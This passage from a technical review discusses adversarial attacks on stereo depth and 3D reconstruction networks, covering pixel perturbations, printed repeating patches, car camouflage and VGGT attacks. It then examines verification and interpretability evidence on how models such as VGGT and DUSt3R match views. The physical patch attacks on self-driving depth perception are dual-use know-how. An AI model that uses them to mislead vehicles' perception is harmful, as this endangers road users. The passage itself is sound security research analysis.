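AANet was the hardest network to fool and PSMNet the easiest. Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to explicit matching. AANet correlates left and right features at each candidate disparity, and DeepPruner compares patches of features, whereas PSMNet stacks the features from both images and relies on learned filters to compare them. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it comes from three networks that differ in many other ways. DeepPruner's advantage also disappeared when the attack took 40 steps.

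Perturbations made for one network also raised the error rates of the others, though by less. The 40-step perturbations made for AANet caused an error rate of 48.08 per cent on PSMNet, while those made for PSMNet caused 8.46 per cent on AANet. Wong and colleagues suggest that AANet's perturbations transfer well because they target two-dimensional convolutions, which all three networks contain. This explanation is doubtful, however, because PSMNet's perturbations tended to transfer best on an older set of KITTI images.

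Adversarial retraining adds perturbed images, with their correct disparities, to the training set. The next table gives error rates under one-step attacks at 0.02. The "old" perturbations were made for the original network and the "new" ones for the retrained network.

| Network and size of perturbation in retraining | Old perturbations | New perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| PSMNet, no retraining | 97.33% | – |
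| PSMNet, 0.002 | 27.03% | 23.74% |
| PSMNet, 0.02 | 2.74% | 13.84% |
| DeepPruner, no retraining | 59.86% | – |
| DeepPruner, 0.002 | 17.99% | 13.01% |
| DeepPruner, 0.02 | 3.33% | 21.39% |

Retraining with the smallest perturbations left accuracy on ordinary images essentially unchanged, and retraining with the largest raised the error rate by about 0.4 percentage points. Similar retraining usually lowers accuracy in image classification, and Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to the geometry of stereo. Their explanation makes sense in the well-determined region, where the perturbation doesn't change the correct disparity, so learning to resist it need not make a network less accurate on ordinary images. But the retrained networks are probably less robust than they appear in the table, because the new attacks took only one step, and 40-step attacks did far more damage to the original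 networks.

### Printed patterns in front of stereo cameras

To use these perturbations on a moving car, an attacker has to alter the images after the cameras record them and before the network receives them. A printed pattern doesn't require this, because it is an ordinary surface in the scene and both cameras record the same ink.

*DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated textures, which are ambiguous for stereo matching in the same way as railings. Plain repetition within a patch hardly affected the network RAFT-Stereo, which estimated the distance to a patch 7 metres away as 7.1 metres. One likely reason is that the edges of the patch reveal which matching is complete, as they do for the four dots. Adding a grid of gaps between the repeated elements raised the estimate to 14.1 metres.

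Xing and colleagues then optimised the texture and the gaps together to make the patch appear far away. In digital tests, with the patch inserted into KITTI images at the correct position for each camera, the attack succeeded on 97 per cent of pixels for DeepPruner, 92 per cent for STTR and 55 per cent for PSMNet. Earlier perturbations reused as patches succeeded on 2 to 8 per cent. They also photographed printed patches with a phone, moving it 30 centimetres between shots to imitate two cameras, and found smaller depth errors than in the digital tests. In a second physical test, they report that the patches disrupted a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense D435i. They show depth maps for both physical tests but give no error rates.

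Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) provide physical measurements in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*. They first optimised the pixels of a patch for each of nine stereo networks and tested it on the other eight. Even the attack that transferred best left the error rate within the patch below 10 per cent in 61 of the 72 combinations. Their next method, PatchHunter, replaces pixel optimisation with a search through about 44,000 patterns that differ in properties such as shape, colour, holes and repetition. The search needs only a network's outputs.

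| Test of PatchHunter's patterns | Type | Wrong pixels within the patch | Same test, pixel-optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI images, nine networks | Digital | 62 to 90% | – |
| CARLA driving simulator, nine networks | Digital | 41 to 76% | – |
| Road vehicle, 2 to 4 m away | Physical | 91% | 44% |
| Road vehicle, 4 to 6 m away | Physical | 67% | 7% |
| Road vehicle, 6 to 8 m away | Physical | 37% | 4% |
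| Road vehicle, 8 to 10 m away | Physical | 22% | 8% |

The physical tests used two networks, Mocha and Monster. Liu and colleagues did not measure the true distance to the patch. Instead, they coloured in the patch in each photograph, ran the same network on the result and treated its output as correct. This is a reasonable substitute, but the figures therefore measure how much the pattern changed the network's output, not the output's error against a laser scan. The effect is weakest at the longer distances, where a car would have more time to act on a correct reading.

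Liu and colleagues say that all the successful patterns share three features: dense holes, repeated blocks and sharp edges. By their own list, only five of the nine have all three, though eight have repeated blocks. Repetition matters for interpreting the results. The printed patches consisted of blocks 10 centimetres wide, and the vehicle's cameras were 30 centimetres apart. Let B be the distance between the cameras, b the width of a block and Z the true distance. A match that is one block out gives a depth of

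Z × B/(B − b) = 1.5Z,

so a patch 4 metres away also fits a distance of 6 metres, except at its edges. Most of the patch therefore fails the condition that no other position on the row looks like a match. Liu and colleagues found that three traditional stereo algorithms, which involve no learning, also went badly wrong on these patterns. Much of the failure thus comes from the difficulty of the image and not from anything the networks learned.

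For three networks, retraining on patterns of this kind reduced the error on the known patterns from over 70 per cent to between 1 and 5 per cent. A new search against the retrained networks found patterns that still caused errors of 29 to 34 per cent.

A pattern without repetition would be a better test of the accuracy requirement. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) cover a whole car with a texture optimised to make its estimated depth blend into the background. They designed the texture by rendering a 3D model of the car separately for each camera, which keeps the two views geometrically consistent. On their blending score, where lower means a more successful attack, the texture scored between 0.06 and 0.08 against five networks. An unaltered car scored between 0.57 and 0.79, and a random texture scored the same to within 0.01, so unusual paint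 alone does not explain the effect. But the optimisation also rewards smooth textures, which could remove the detail that matching requires. Running a simple patch-matching program on the same images would show whether they still contain enough detail to determine the car's depth.

### Attacks on feed-forward 3D reconstruction

VGGT accepts one or more images, which allows a similar comparison between determined and undetermined scenes. Unlike a single photograph, 25 photographs of a still, textured object determine its shape except for overall scale. If VGGT relies on the evidence from multiple views, adversarial attacks on it should become harder as the number of views grows.

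Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, trained a second network to produce perturbations for all the views at once. They compared the 3D points that VGGT outputs before and after the perturbation using the Chamfer distance, which is based on how far each point in one set is from the nearest point in the other. All of these tests are digital.

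| Images | Random noise | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs, 1 view | 0.534 | 1.566 |
| CO3D objects, 1 view | 0.678 | 1.995 |
| CO3D objects, 25 views | 0.672 | 2.047 |
| LLFF scenes, 1 view | 0.912 | 1.975 |
| LLFF scenes, 25 views | 0.982 | 1.910 |

The perturbations did about as much damage with 25 views as with one. Extra views helped VGGT against a simpler version of the attack that did not coordinate the perturbations between images, and with 32 views VGGT partly recovered the scene. This suggests that VGGT combines evidence from different views, and that the full attack works by corrupting all of them in a coordinated way.

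The scores should be read with some caution. Random noise has between a third and a half of the effect of the attack, though Song and colleagues call its effect negligible. Their perturbations are also larger than those in the stereo experiments. They report an image signal-to-noise ratio of 29.8 decibels, which implies a typical change of about 8 brightness steps out of 255.

A bigger problem is that Song and colleagues trained the attack to pull the 3D points towards the origin. Halving every coordinate would do this and increase the Chamfer distance, but it would leave the shape intact, and the smaller scene would fit the images equally well. The reconstructions they show are visibly broken, so the attack does more than shrink the scene. Fitting the scale before measuring the distance would show how much of the increase comes from shrinkage.

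Qiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSplat*, attacked three networks that turn two photographs into a 3D scene made of coloured, partly transparent ellipsoids, from which a computer can draw new views. These attacks were digital too. They changed the photographs by at most 8 brightness steps and used only the networks' inputs and outputs. On one dataset, the error in the new views rose from 0.17–0.27 to 0.42–0.59 on a scale of perceptual difference where 0 means identical. This error measures picture quality, not geometry, and Qiao and colleagues observed drastic changes in the ellipsoids' colour and opacity, which can spoil a picture even if the shapes are right.

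### Do these failures count against a specification?

The accuracy requirement applies to every scene in the domain, so one confirmed violation shows that a network does not meet it, even though inputs like the perturbed KITTI images would almost never arise by chance. How often violations occur matters for estimating how much harm the network will do. Designers who care only about average performance can write a requirement about probabilities instead. They then need a reason to believe that nobody will deliberately choose inputs that make the network fail, and a printed patch makes that belief harder to defend.

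Wong and colleagues consider their attacks infeasible in practice, because attackers rarely have full access to a network and each 40-step perturbation takes about 30 seconds to compute. They add that cars usually have other range sensors. Full access is not always necessary, however. PatchHunter needs only a network's outputs, and its patterns often work on networks that it never queried. Qiao and colleagues also attacked networks without access to their internals, but they needed 10,000 rounds with at least 40 trial perturbations each, or over 400,000 runs of the network.

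Who found an input and how they found it matter for security, but none of the specification's four clauses (domain, relation, tolerance and fallback) mentions either. A tester may therefore use any information about the network.

The objection that perturbed images fall outside the specification is partly correct. A matte surface cannot have one set of markings for the left camera and another for the right, so perfect cameras could not produce the images that Wong and colleagues used from any scene in the domain. But real cameras are imperfect, so a domain clause has to state how much pixel error it allows. If it allows any error up to 0.02, the perturbed images are inside the domain. If it allows only independent random noise, they are possible but extremely unlikely, and the failure matters little.

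| Input | Inside the domain? | Clause that a wrong depth violates |
|---|---|---|
| Different pixel changes in the left and right images | Only if the domain clause allows pixel errors of that size | Relation and tolerance, where wrong matches differ by more than four times the bound |
| Printed pattern that repeats | Yes | Fallback, over most of the pattern |
| Printed camouflage with distinctive detail | Yes | Relation and tolerance |
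| Pixel changes in VGGT's input views | Only if the domain clause allows them | Relation and tolerance, after fitting the overall scale |

A stereo network that marked a repeating patch as "undetermined" would pass. The tested networks instead gave an unflagged and often wrong disparity.

### What verification of local robustness proves

An attack that fails proves nothing about the perturbations it did not try. Formal verification covers all of them. For a given input x and pixel p, it aims to prove that

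|N(x′, p) − N(x, p)| ≤ δ

for every x′ whose pixel values all lie within ε of those in x. Here N is the network's output and δ is the largest change that the tester accepts.

A basic method replaces each pixel value with a range and calculates the range of every later quantity. Suppose a unit in the network computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.1 and outputs zero if the result is negative. If x₁ is between 0.48 and 0.52 and x₂ is between 0.28 and 0.32, the output must lie between 0.10 and 0.30. The next layer takes these ranges as its input, and the calculation continues through the network to give a range for the disparity. This range contains every possible value, but it can be wider than necessary because the method ignores how quantities depend on each other. For example, if a later unit subtracts this output from itself, the result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.20 to 0.20. The network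 may therefore be robust even if the final range is too wide to prove it.

This proof compares the network's outputs only with each other, so a network with a constant output passes, as it does for semantic robustness. A network that misjudges the distance to the underside of the trailer could also pass, as long as it makes the same mistake on all the nearby images.

Proving correctness as well as robustness requires the true disparity D(p). If the network's error on the original image is at most τ − δ, and the true disparity is the same for every image in the range, then the error is at most τ for all of them. Verification can therefore extend one correct answer to a guarantee for every image in the range, which sampling cannot do. But the range is small, and the next frame of the same video is usually outside it. If a white lane marking with a brightness of 0.9 shifts by one pixel against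 a road with a brightness of 0.3, some pixel values change by 0.6, which is thirty times the largest bound that Wong and colleagues used.

Robustness can even conflict with correctness. If a wall has faint markings that vary in brightness by no more than 0.02, a perturbation within that bound can move all the markings in the right image 5 pixels to the left. The new image pair is exactly what the cameras would record if the wall were closer and its disparity 5 pixels larger. A network that meets the specification must therefore change its answer by about 5 pixels. If a network's answer provably changes by less than 1 pixel, it must be wrong by more than 2 pixels on at least one of the two walls.

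## Looking inside the model for the assumed geometry

Output tests reveal a shortcut only if they include an image on which it fails, and a tester may never think of such an image. The underside of the trailer is one example, because it breaks the shortcut of using height below the horizon. Examining a network's internal activity might reveal an unsuspected shortcut, or give reason to expect correct outputs on untested images.

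Internal evidence can show whether the network represents the quantity the specification relies on, such as disparity or the relative position of the cameras, and whether the output depends on that representation. Probes test only whether the quantity is represented, and they can mislead even about that. On the flat road from the earlier examples, a point's distance below the horizon in rows is always three times its disparity in pixels. A probe trained on such images could therefore predict disparity perfectly from a network that encodes only distance below the horizon, by dividing by three. For the trailer, which appears 70 rows below the horizon, the same probe would give a disparity of about 23 pixels instead of 35. To test whether the output depends on a quantity, researchers have to intervene by changing part of the network's activity and measuring the effect on the output.

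He and colleagues suggest that every study of this kind state which of Marr's levels its main claim is about. Most of the findings below are about the algorithm. They are also indirect evidence about the computational level, because knowing how a network works narrows down the functions it could be computing.

### Reading the cameras' geometry from three models

Feed-forward 3D reconstruction models are a good test case because their designers built little geometry into them. *Review of Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the move to these models as a shift from explicit geometric constraints to regularities learned from data, such as the flatness of surfaces. This fairly describes how engineers build the models, but the models may also have learned the geometry.

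DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3 are all transformers. A transformer divides each image into small square patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. VGGT and Depth Anything 3 also keep a camera token for each image. In every layer, components called attention heads update the tokens. A head gives each pair of tokens p and q a score s(p, q), turns the scores into weights

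a(p, q) = exp s(p, q) / (sum over r of exp s(p, r)),

and adds to token p a mixture of information from the other tokens in proportion to these weights. When p and q belong to different images, the head carries information from one view to the other.

Bratulić and colleagues looked inside all three models for the fundamental matrix, which expresses the epipolar constraint between two views. On each layer of each model, they trained a separate two-layer probe to estimate the matrix from the camera tokens (for DUSt3R, from an average of the features) by reducing the Sampson error on true matches. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the error fell sharply around layers 12 to 14 and kept falling up to the last layer. In DUSt3R, the estimates were already good in the early decoder blocks and became slightly worse in the last ones.

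None of the models was trained to predict the fundamental matrix. But VGGT's training does include the cameras' positions and focal lengths, from which the matrix follows by a formula, so a probe should be able to find it near VGGT's output. The matrix's quite sudden appearance halfway through is more informative. For Depth Anything 3, the architecture explains part of the timing, since its heads cannot pass information between images before layer 9. VGGT's heads can do so from the start, so training causes the delay in that model.

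The probes' results depended on what VGGT had already computed. The same type of probe did badly on VGGT's early layers, while linear probes and probes trained for a single pass over the data showed the same pattern across layers, with larger errors. The evidence from DTU, one of the photographic datasets, is weaker because all its scenes were photographed from the same 49 camera positions, so a probe could do well by recognising the two positions and recalling the matrix that goes with them. The pattern was the same in ETH3D and in the synthetic scenes that Bratulić and colleagues rendered from ShapeNet objects, where the cameras vary much more.

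They also report that the estimated matrices came closest to having rank 2 in about the same layers, although the probes' training did not enforce this. I would not count this as separate evidence, because the true matrix has rank 2, so any accurate estimate of it will be close to rank 2.

### Heads that match points

A model could work out the cameras' geometry by matching points between images, as older software does, or by recognising the object and judging which way it faces in each view. To look for matching, Bratulić and colleagues took each patch in one image, found the patch in the other image that a given attention head weighted most heavily, and checked whether the two patches showed the same part of the surface.

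Many heads often passed this check. In VGGT, these heads are concentrated between layers 10 and 16, so matching begins shortly before the probes' error drops. The small, large and giant versions of Depth Anything 3 also have them in their middle layers. DUSt3R has them from its first decoder block, which fits the early success of its probes. The same layers stood out on real photographs.

VGGT's early layers match parts of the same kind, so a chair leg in one image may be paired with the wrong chair leg in another. Bratulić and colleagues tested this with pairs of photographs of different individuals, such as two birds, where the left wing of one corresponds to the left wing of the other. Features from the early layers supported this matching best, and it declined once geometric matching had appeared.

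### Disabling the heads

Matching that precedes good estimates of the geometry might not help produce them. Bratulić and colleagues therefore disabled the heads that matched best, setting different amounts of their attention to zero.

| Scope | What they set to zero |
|---|---|
| Whole head | All of the head's attention |
| Image map | A patch's attention to every patch of the other image |
| Block | Its attention to a 5-by-5 block around the true match |
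| Patch | Its attention to the true match alone |

They calculated a fundamental matrix from the camera positions that the model then output, and compared its Sampson error with that of the intact model. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, disabling strong matching heads in the middle layers increased the error to the point of complete failure. Disabling four heads in a single layer of VGGT caused substantial damage. Disabling heads in randomly chosen early or late layers had little effect. In DUSt3R, the early layers mattered most. With the two widest scopes, 72 per cent of cases produced no valid camera position, so the reported errors for those scopes describe only the remaining cases.

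This is much better evidence than the probes provide. But Bratulić and colleagues caution that it does not prove that matching alone produces the geometry, because the same heads may also do other things. Removing only the links between true matches does less damage than disabling whole heads, and for some combinations of heads it may do hardly any. They explain that a model can still use the neighbouring patches, which is plausible because a neighbour's match gives nearly the same information. But the damage would also be smaller if disabling whole heads removed something other than matches that the model needs.

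The choice of baseline also matters, because middle layers might be more fragile than early and late ones whatever their heads do. A closer comparison would be to disable other heads in the same middle layers, ones that do not match points.

The error they measured also concerns only the cameras, since the epipolar constraint does not test depth. A model could find the cameras' positions by matching points between images and still estimate depth mostly from cues in a single image.

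### Masked patches and repeated objects

Bratulić and colleagues then studied how VGGT copes when matching is difficult. They covered selected patches and their immediate neighbours with white in one image of each pair, using 40 scenes in which the two viewpoints differed by 10 to 25 degrees. VGGT has 384 heads in its global attention layers. Of the heads that had matched a patch correctly before it was covered, about half still picked out its position afterwards. The Sampson error rose only slightly, while it rose clearly for two methods that match points and then calculate the matrix from them. (As described, that calculation used all the matches. Reconstruction software normally discards those that disagree with the rest, and might have coped better.)

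The white square contains no trace of the surface behind it, so these heads must rely on other information. Bratulić and colleagues suggest that VGGT fills in the missing content using learned knowledge of how objects look, perhaps because DINOv2, the network it is built on, learned partly by restoring hidden parts of images. But smoothness could also explain the result. If the patches around the square have all moved five places to the left, the hidden patch has probably done the same, and Marr and Poggio's network filled in areas without dots this way. Covering a place where the depth jumps would help distinguish the explanations, because smoothness would then predict the wrong match.

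VGGT's estimate of the cameras' relative position changes little, which is correct under the specification because the uncovered points still determine that position. The covered surface is visible to only one camera, so its depth is outside the well-determined region, and any match VGGT fills in there is a guess. Bratulić and colleagues also consider filling in these matches potentially undesirable for reconstruction.

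In another test, Bratulić and colleagues arranged several copies of a symmetric object, such as a bottle, in a circle. Under even lighting, the images contained nothing to tell the copies apart, and every method failed, including VGGT. When light from one side cast shadows, VGGT did comparatively well, while the older methods still failed. They attribute this difference to learned priors about appearance. But a shadow that stays still between two photographs marks a place on a surface as well as paint does, so the images with shadows also contain more evidence about the correct answer. VGGT may simply have used evidence from a wider area than methods that compare small patches can.

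Tests with altered lighting provide some further support for matching. VGGT failed more often when one image of a pair had coloured light or light from directly above, but it performed well when both images had the same altered lighting. If VGGT processed each view separately, altering both images should harm performance at least as much as altering one. A system that compares the views would show the observed pattern, because it relies on a surface looking alike in both.

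So geometry and learned priors can't be sharply separated in these models. VGGT's matching heads appear to supply most of what it needs to place the cameras, and learned regularities help decide which matches to make when the evidence is thin. This combination reduces precision. For cameras close together, the older methods had a lower median error than VGGT in the cases where they worked.

### Where DUSt3R gets its depth

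Stary, Gaubil and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding multi-view transformers*, probed a version of DUSt3R for the 3D position of every pixel. Each probe received only one patch's token at a time, so it had to rely on position information already encoded in that token. With access to the whole image, a probe might have computed the geometry itself. They trained the probes on 100,000 rendered indoor images and placed them after every step of the decoder, the part of the model in which the two views exchange information.

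DUSt3R had already largely estimated the first view's shape from one image before the decoder began. The average error in depth read from the first view still fell from 7.7 per cent after the first decoder block to 3.8 per cent after the last.

The second view's patches start in the wrong places and move into position over several blocks. Heads that compare the two views move some patches towards their matches, which distorts the second view's shape, and heads that work within the second view then align the remaining patches with those. For two photographs of a hydrant that overlapped heavily, the estimated rotation between the cameras was correct after one block. For chairs photographed from opposite sides it took several blocks, and for a tree stump photographed from opposite sides the estimate was never correct.

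The proportion of matches that landed within one patch of the true position rose from 40 per cent at the start of the decoder to over 60 per cent after six blocks. These figures are somewhat inflated because Stary and colleagues used the true matches to pick the best head in each layer. As in VGGT, early heads confuse similar parts, such as the two armrests of a chair, and later heads distinguish them.

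These findings may help to explain why DUSt3R did no better than single-image models on printed pictures and painted surfaces in the tests by Yao and colleagues. If the model has largely computed the first view's shape before it compares the images, matching has to correct an existing estimate. Running the same analysis on those scenes would test this idea. If the matches were correct but the output still contained a false hole, the model would have produced a shape that contradicted its own matches. Incorrect matches would show that the error arose during matching or earlier.

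Stary and colleagues also conclude that DUSt3R probably does not use an overall estimate of the second camera's position. Four heads attend to a few tokens regardless of the patch, and these tokens could store such an estimate. When the researchers blocked them in the second decoder block, the result hardly changed. But they report this intervention for one example, the hydrant, whose rotation was already correct after the first block, so blocking the tokens at that stage might have done no harm even if they had carried the rotation.

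The conclusion can be true even though Bratulić and colleagues succeeded in reading the fundamental matrix from DUSt3R. If every patch encodes its own 3D position, those positions together imply where the cameras are, and a probe can learn to calculate this even if DUSt3R never does.

A probe's failure also needs careful interpretation. When Stary and colleagues trained probes to read depth in metres, the error after the last decoder block was 14.9 per cent instead of 3.8, probably because DUSt3R represents shape without a fixed scale. A tester who had probed only for depth in metres would therefore have underestimated what the model contains.

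### Recognising an unrelated photograph too late

VGGT computes information about which input images belong to a scene, but does not fully use it. Internet photo collections often include images of other scenes, and older reconstruction software removes them by checking whether their matches are geometrically consistent. VGGT has no such step. In *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers*, Han, Hong and colleagues (2025) mixed 30 photographs of a landmark with 10, 30 or 50 from other scenes and compared the features that VGGT computed for each image. In early layers, the features of relevant and irrelevant images hardly differed, but the difference grew with depth and was largest in the last layer.

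They then ran VGGT once, discarded every image whose last-layer features were too unlike those of a reference image, and ran it again on the rest. The table gives the error in the estimated camera positions after they are aligned with the true ones.

| Unrelated images added to 30 good ones | VGGT alone | VGGT run again after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.307 | 0.264 |
| 30 | 0.361 | 0.265 |
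| 50 | 0.383 | 0.266 |

Han and colleagues chose the filter's threshold partly on these same landmark scenes, but the filter also reduced the error on ETH3D, which they did not use to set the threshold. On ETH3D, the unrelated images harmed the camera positions much more than the depth maps. The filter was less reliable on RobustNeRF, where it caught only about 59 per cent of the unrelated images.

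A probe applied to VGGT's last layer would have correctly shown that the model can distinguish related images from unrelated ones. VGGT is still unsafe to use on mixed collections, most likely because this distinction becomes clear only after earlier layers have mixed information from all the images. The model does make some use of the distinction, since its last layer gives unrelated images less attention, and the output might be even worse without that.

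### Marr's stages in networks that process faces

Marr also proposed that vision builds a sequence of representations, starting with a two-dimensional sketch of edges and other image features, then a "2.5D" sketch of the visible surfaces from the viewer's position, and finally a 3D model that describes the object independently of the viewpoint. *Revisiting Marr in Face* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) looked for these stages in neural networks that process pictures of faces.

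Their "graphics probe" converts internal activity into a depth map, a map of surface colour, a camera direction and a light source. A rendering program makes a picture from these, and training reduces the difference between that picture and the original photograph. The results for their main network were as follows:

| Level | Part of the image's width available | Variation in depth (thousandths) | Variation in surface direction (thousandths) |
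|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A quarter | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Middle | Half | 2.0 | 52.4 |
| High | All | 16.3 | 41.8 |

The low level produced a flat picture, the middle level a shallow relief with realistic shading, and the high level a full head that the camera could view from different sides. Four other architectures gave a similar progression. Zhu and colleagues consider this empirical support for Marr's theory.

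I think the finding supports a narrower claim about networks trained to reconstruct faces through a 3D renderer. The network itself was trained to reduce the rendering error, so it learned to supply the information the probes needed. A network trained only to recognise people might not have these stages. The designers also supplied a natural constraint by rewarding faces whose left and right halves match. The main network's middle level processes only half the image's width at a time, which makes it hard to judge the direction of the whole head. This limit cannot fully explain the progression, however, because the progression also appeared in a standard vision transformer, whose layers can draw on the whole image.

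Zhu and colleagues' most useful result comes from changing the training data. When every training picture showed a face from the same direction, even the high level produced only a shallow relief. This makes sense because, from one direction and under suitable lighting, a shallow relief can look the same as a deep shape, so the training did not require the network to recover full depth. Zhu and colleagues did not intervene on the stages. The sequence of stages belongs to Marr's theory of representation, so a network could meet a computational-level specification for face shape without following that sequence.

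### What implementing a computation requires

Suppose researchers want to claim that a network works out depth by matching, and not just that it contains matches. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a condition that any such claim must satisfy. Write the proposed computation as a small causal model H. For a network that takes a stereo pair and outputs depth in metres, H could find the shift D at which the images match and then output 350/D, using the rig from the earlier examples. The network L implements H only if there is a translation α from the network's states to the values of H's variables, and a translation β from changes in the network to changes in H, such that

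α(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change β(i))

for every change i in an agreed set. "Run" means the values that result from letting the system operate. In other words, one can change the network and translate the result, or translate the change and run H, and the answers must agree.

Disabling attention heads is only a weak test of this condition, which requires the output to change in the way H predicts, not just get worse. Setting attention to zero may also put the network into a state that no image would produce. An interchange intervention avoids both problems by running the network on two inputs and copying one part's activity from one run into the other.

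Researchers could test H with two image pairs. The first shows the flat road at 10 metres, where the disparity is 35. The second is the same pair with the right image moved so that the disparity is 45. They would then copy the activity that supposedly carries D from the second run into the first. If H is correct, the output should fall from 10 metres to 7.8. A network that relies on height will still output 10, because the left image is the same in both runs. If the second pair had instead shown another point on the flat road, disparity and height would have changed together, and the test could not have shown which one the copied activity carried. An intervention therefore shows what the output depends on only for the inputs that researchers used.

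Geiger and colleagues also list three requirements for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. For VGGT's matching heads, the comparison with true matches shows that they carry the information, and the disabling experiments are good evidence that the model uses it. Making a head pick the wrong patch and finding that the predicted camera position changes accordingly would be evidence that the head can misrepresent a match.

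The variable D need not correspond to any particular set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious procedure is to judge whether each pair matches and then compare the two judgments. Researchers found no group of neurons that corresponded to these intermediate judgments, but they did find the judgments after rotating the coordinates of a layer, so that each variable was spread over many neurons.

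Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if such a translation can be arbitrarily complicated, practically any network that performs a task satisfies the condition for any algorithm that performs it. A network that measures height could then count as implementing stereo matching if the task included only flat roads. One response is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations and other linear ones, but nobody has shown that networks always encode their variables so simply.

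Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept even complicated translations to explain only a single, precisely defined behaviour. They ask for more when the aim is to predict how a system will respond to new inputs, and they cite work on language models in which variables found with linear translations helped to predict performance on unfamiliar versions of a task. Such prediction is also the main reason to look inside a depth network. A tester could locate the activity that seems to carry disparity on flat roads, fix the translation, and then repeat the swaps on trailers, ramps and painted holes without adjusting it. If the swaps no longer had the predicted effect, the translation would have held only for flat roads.
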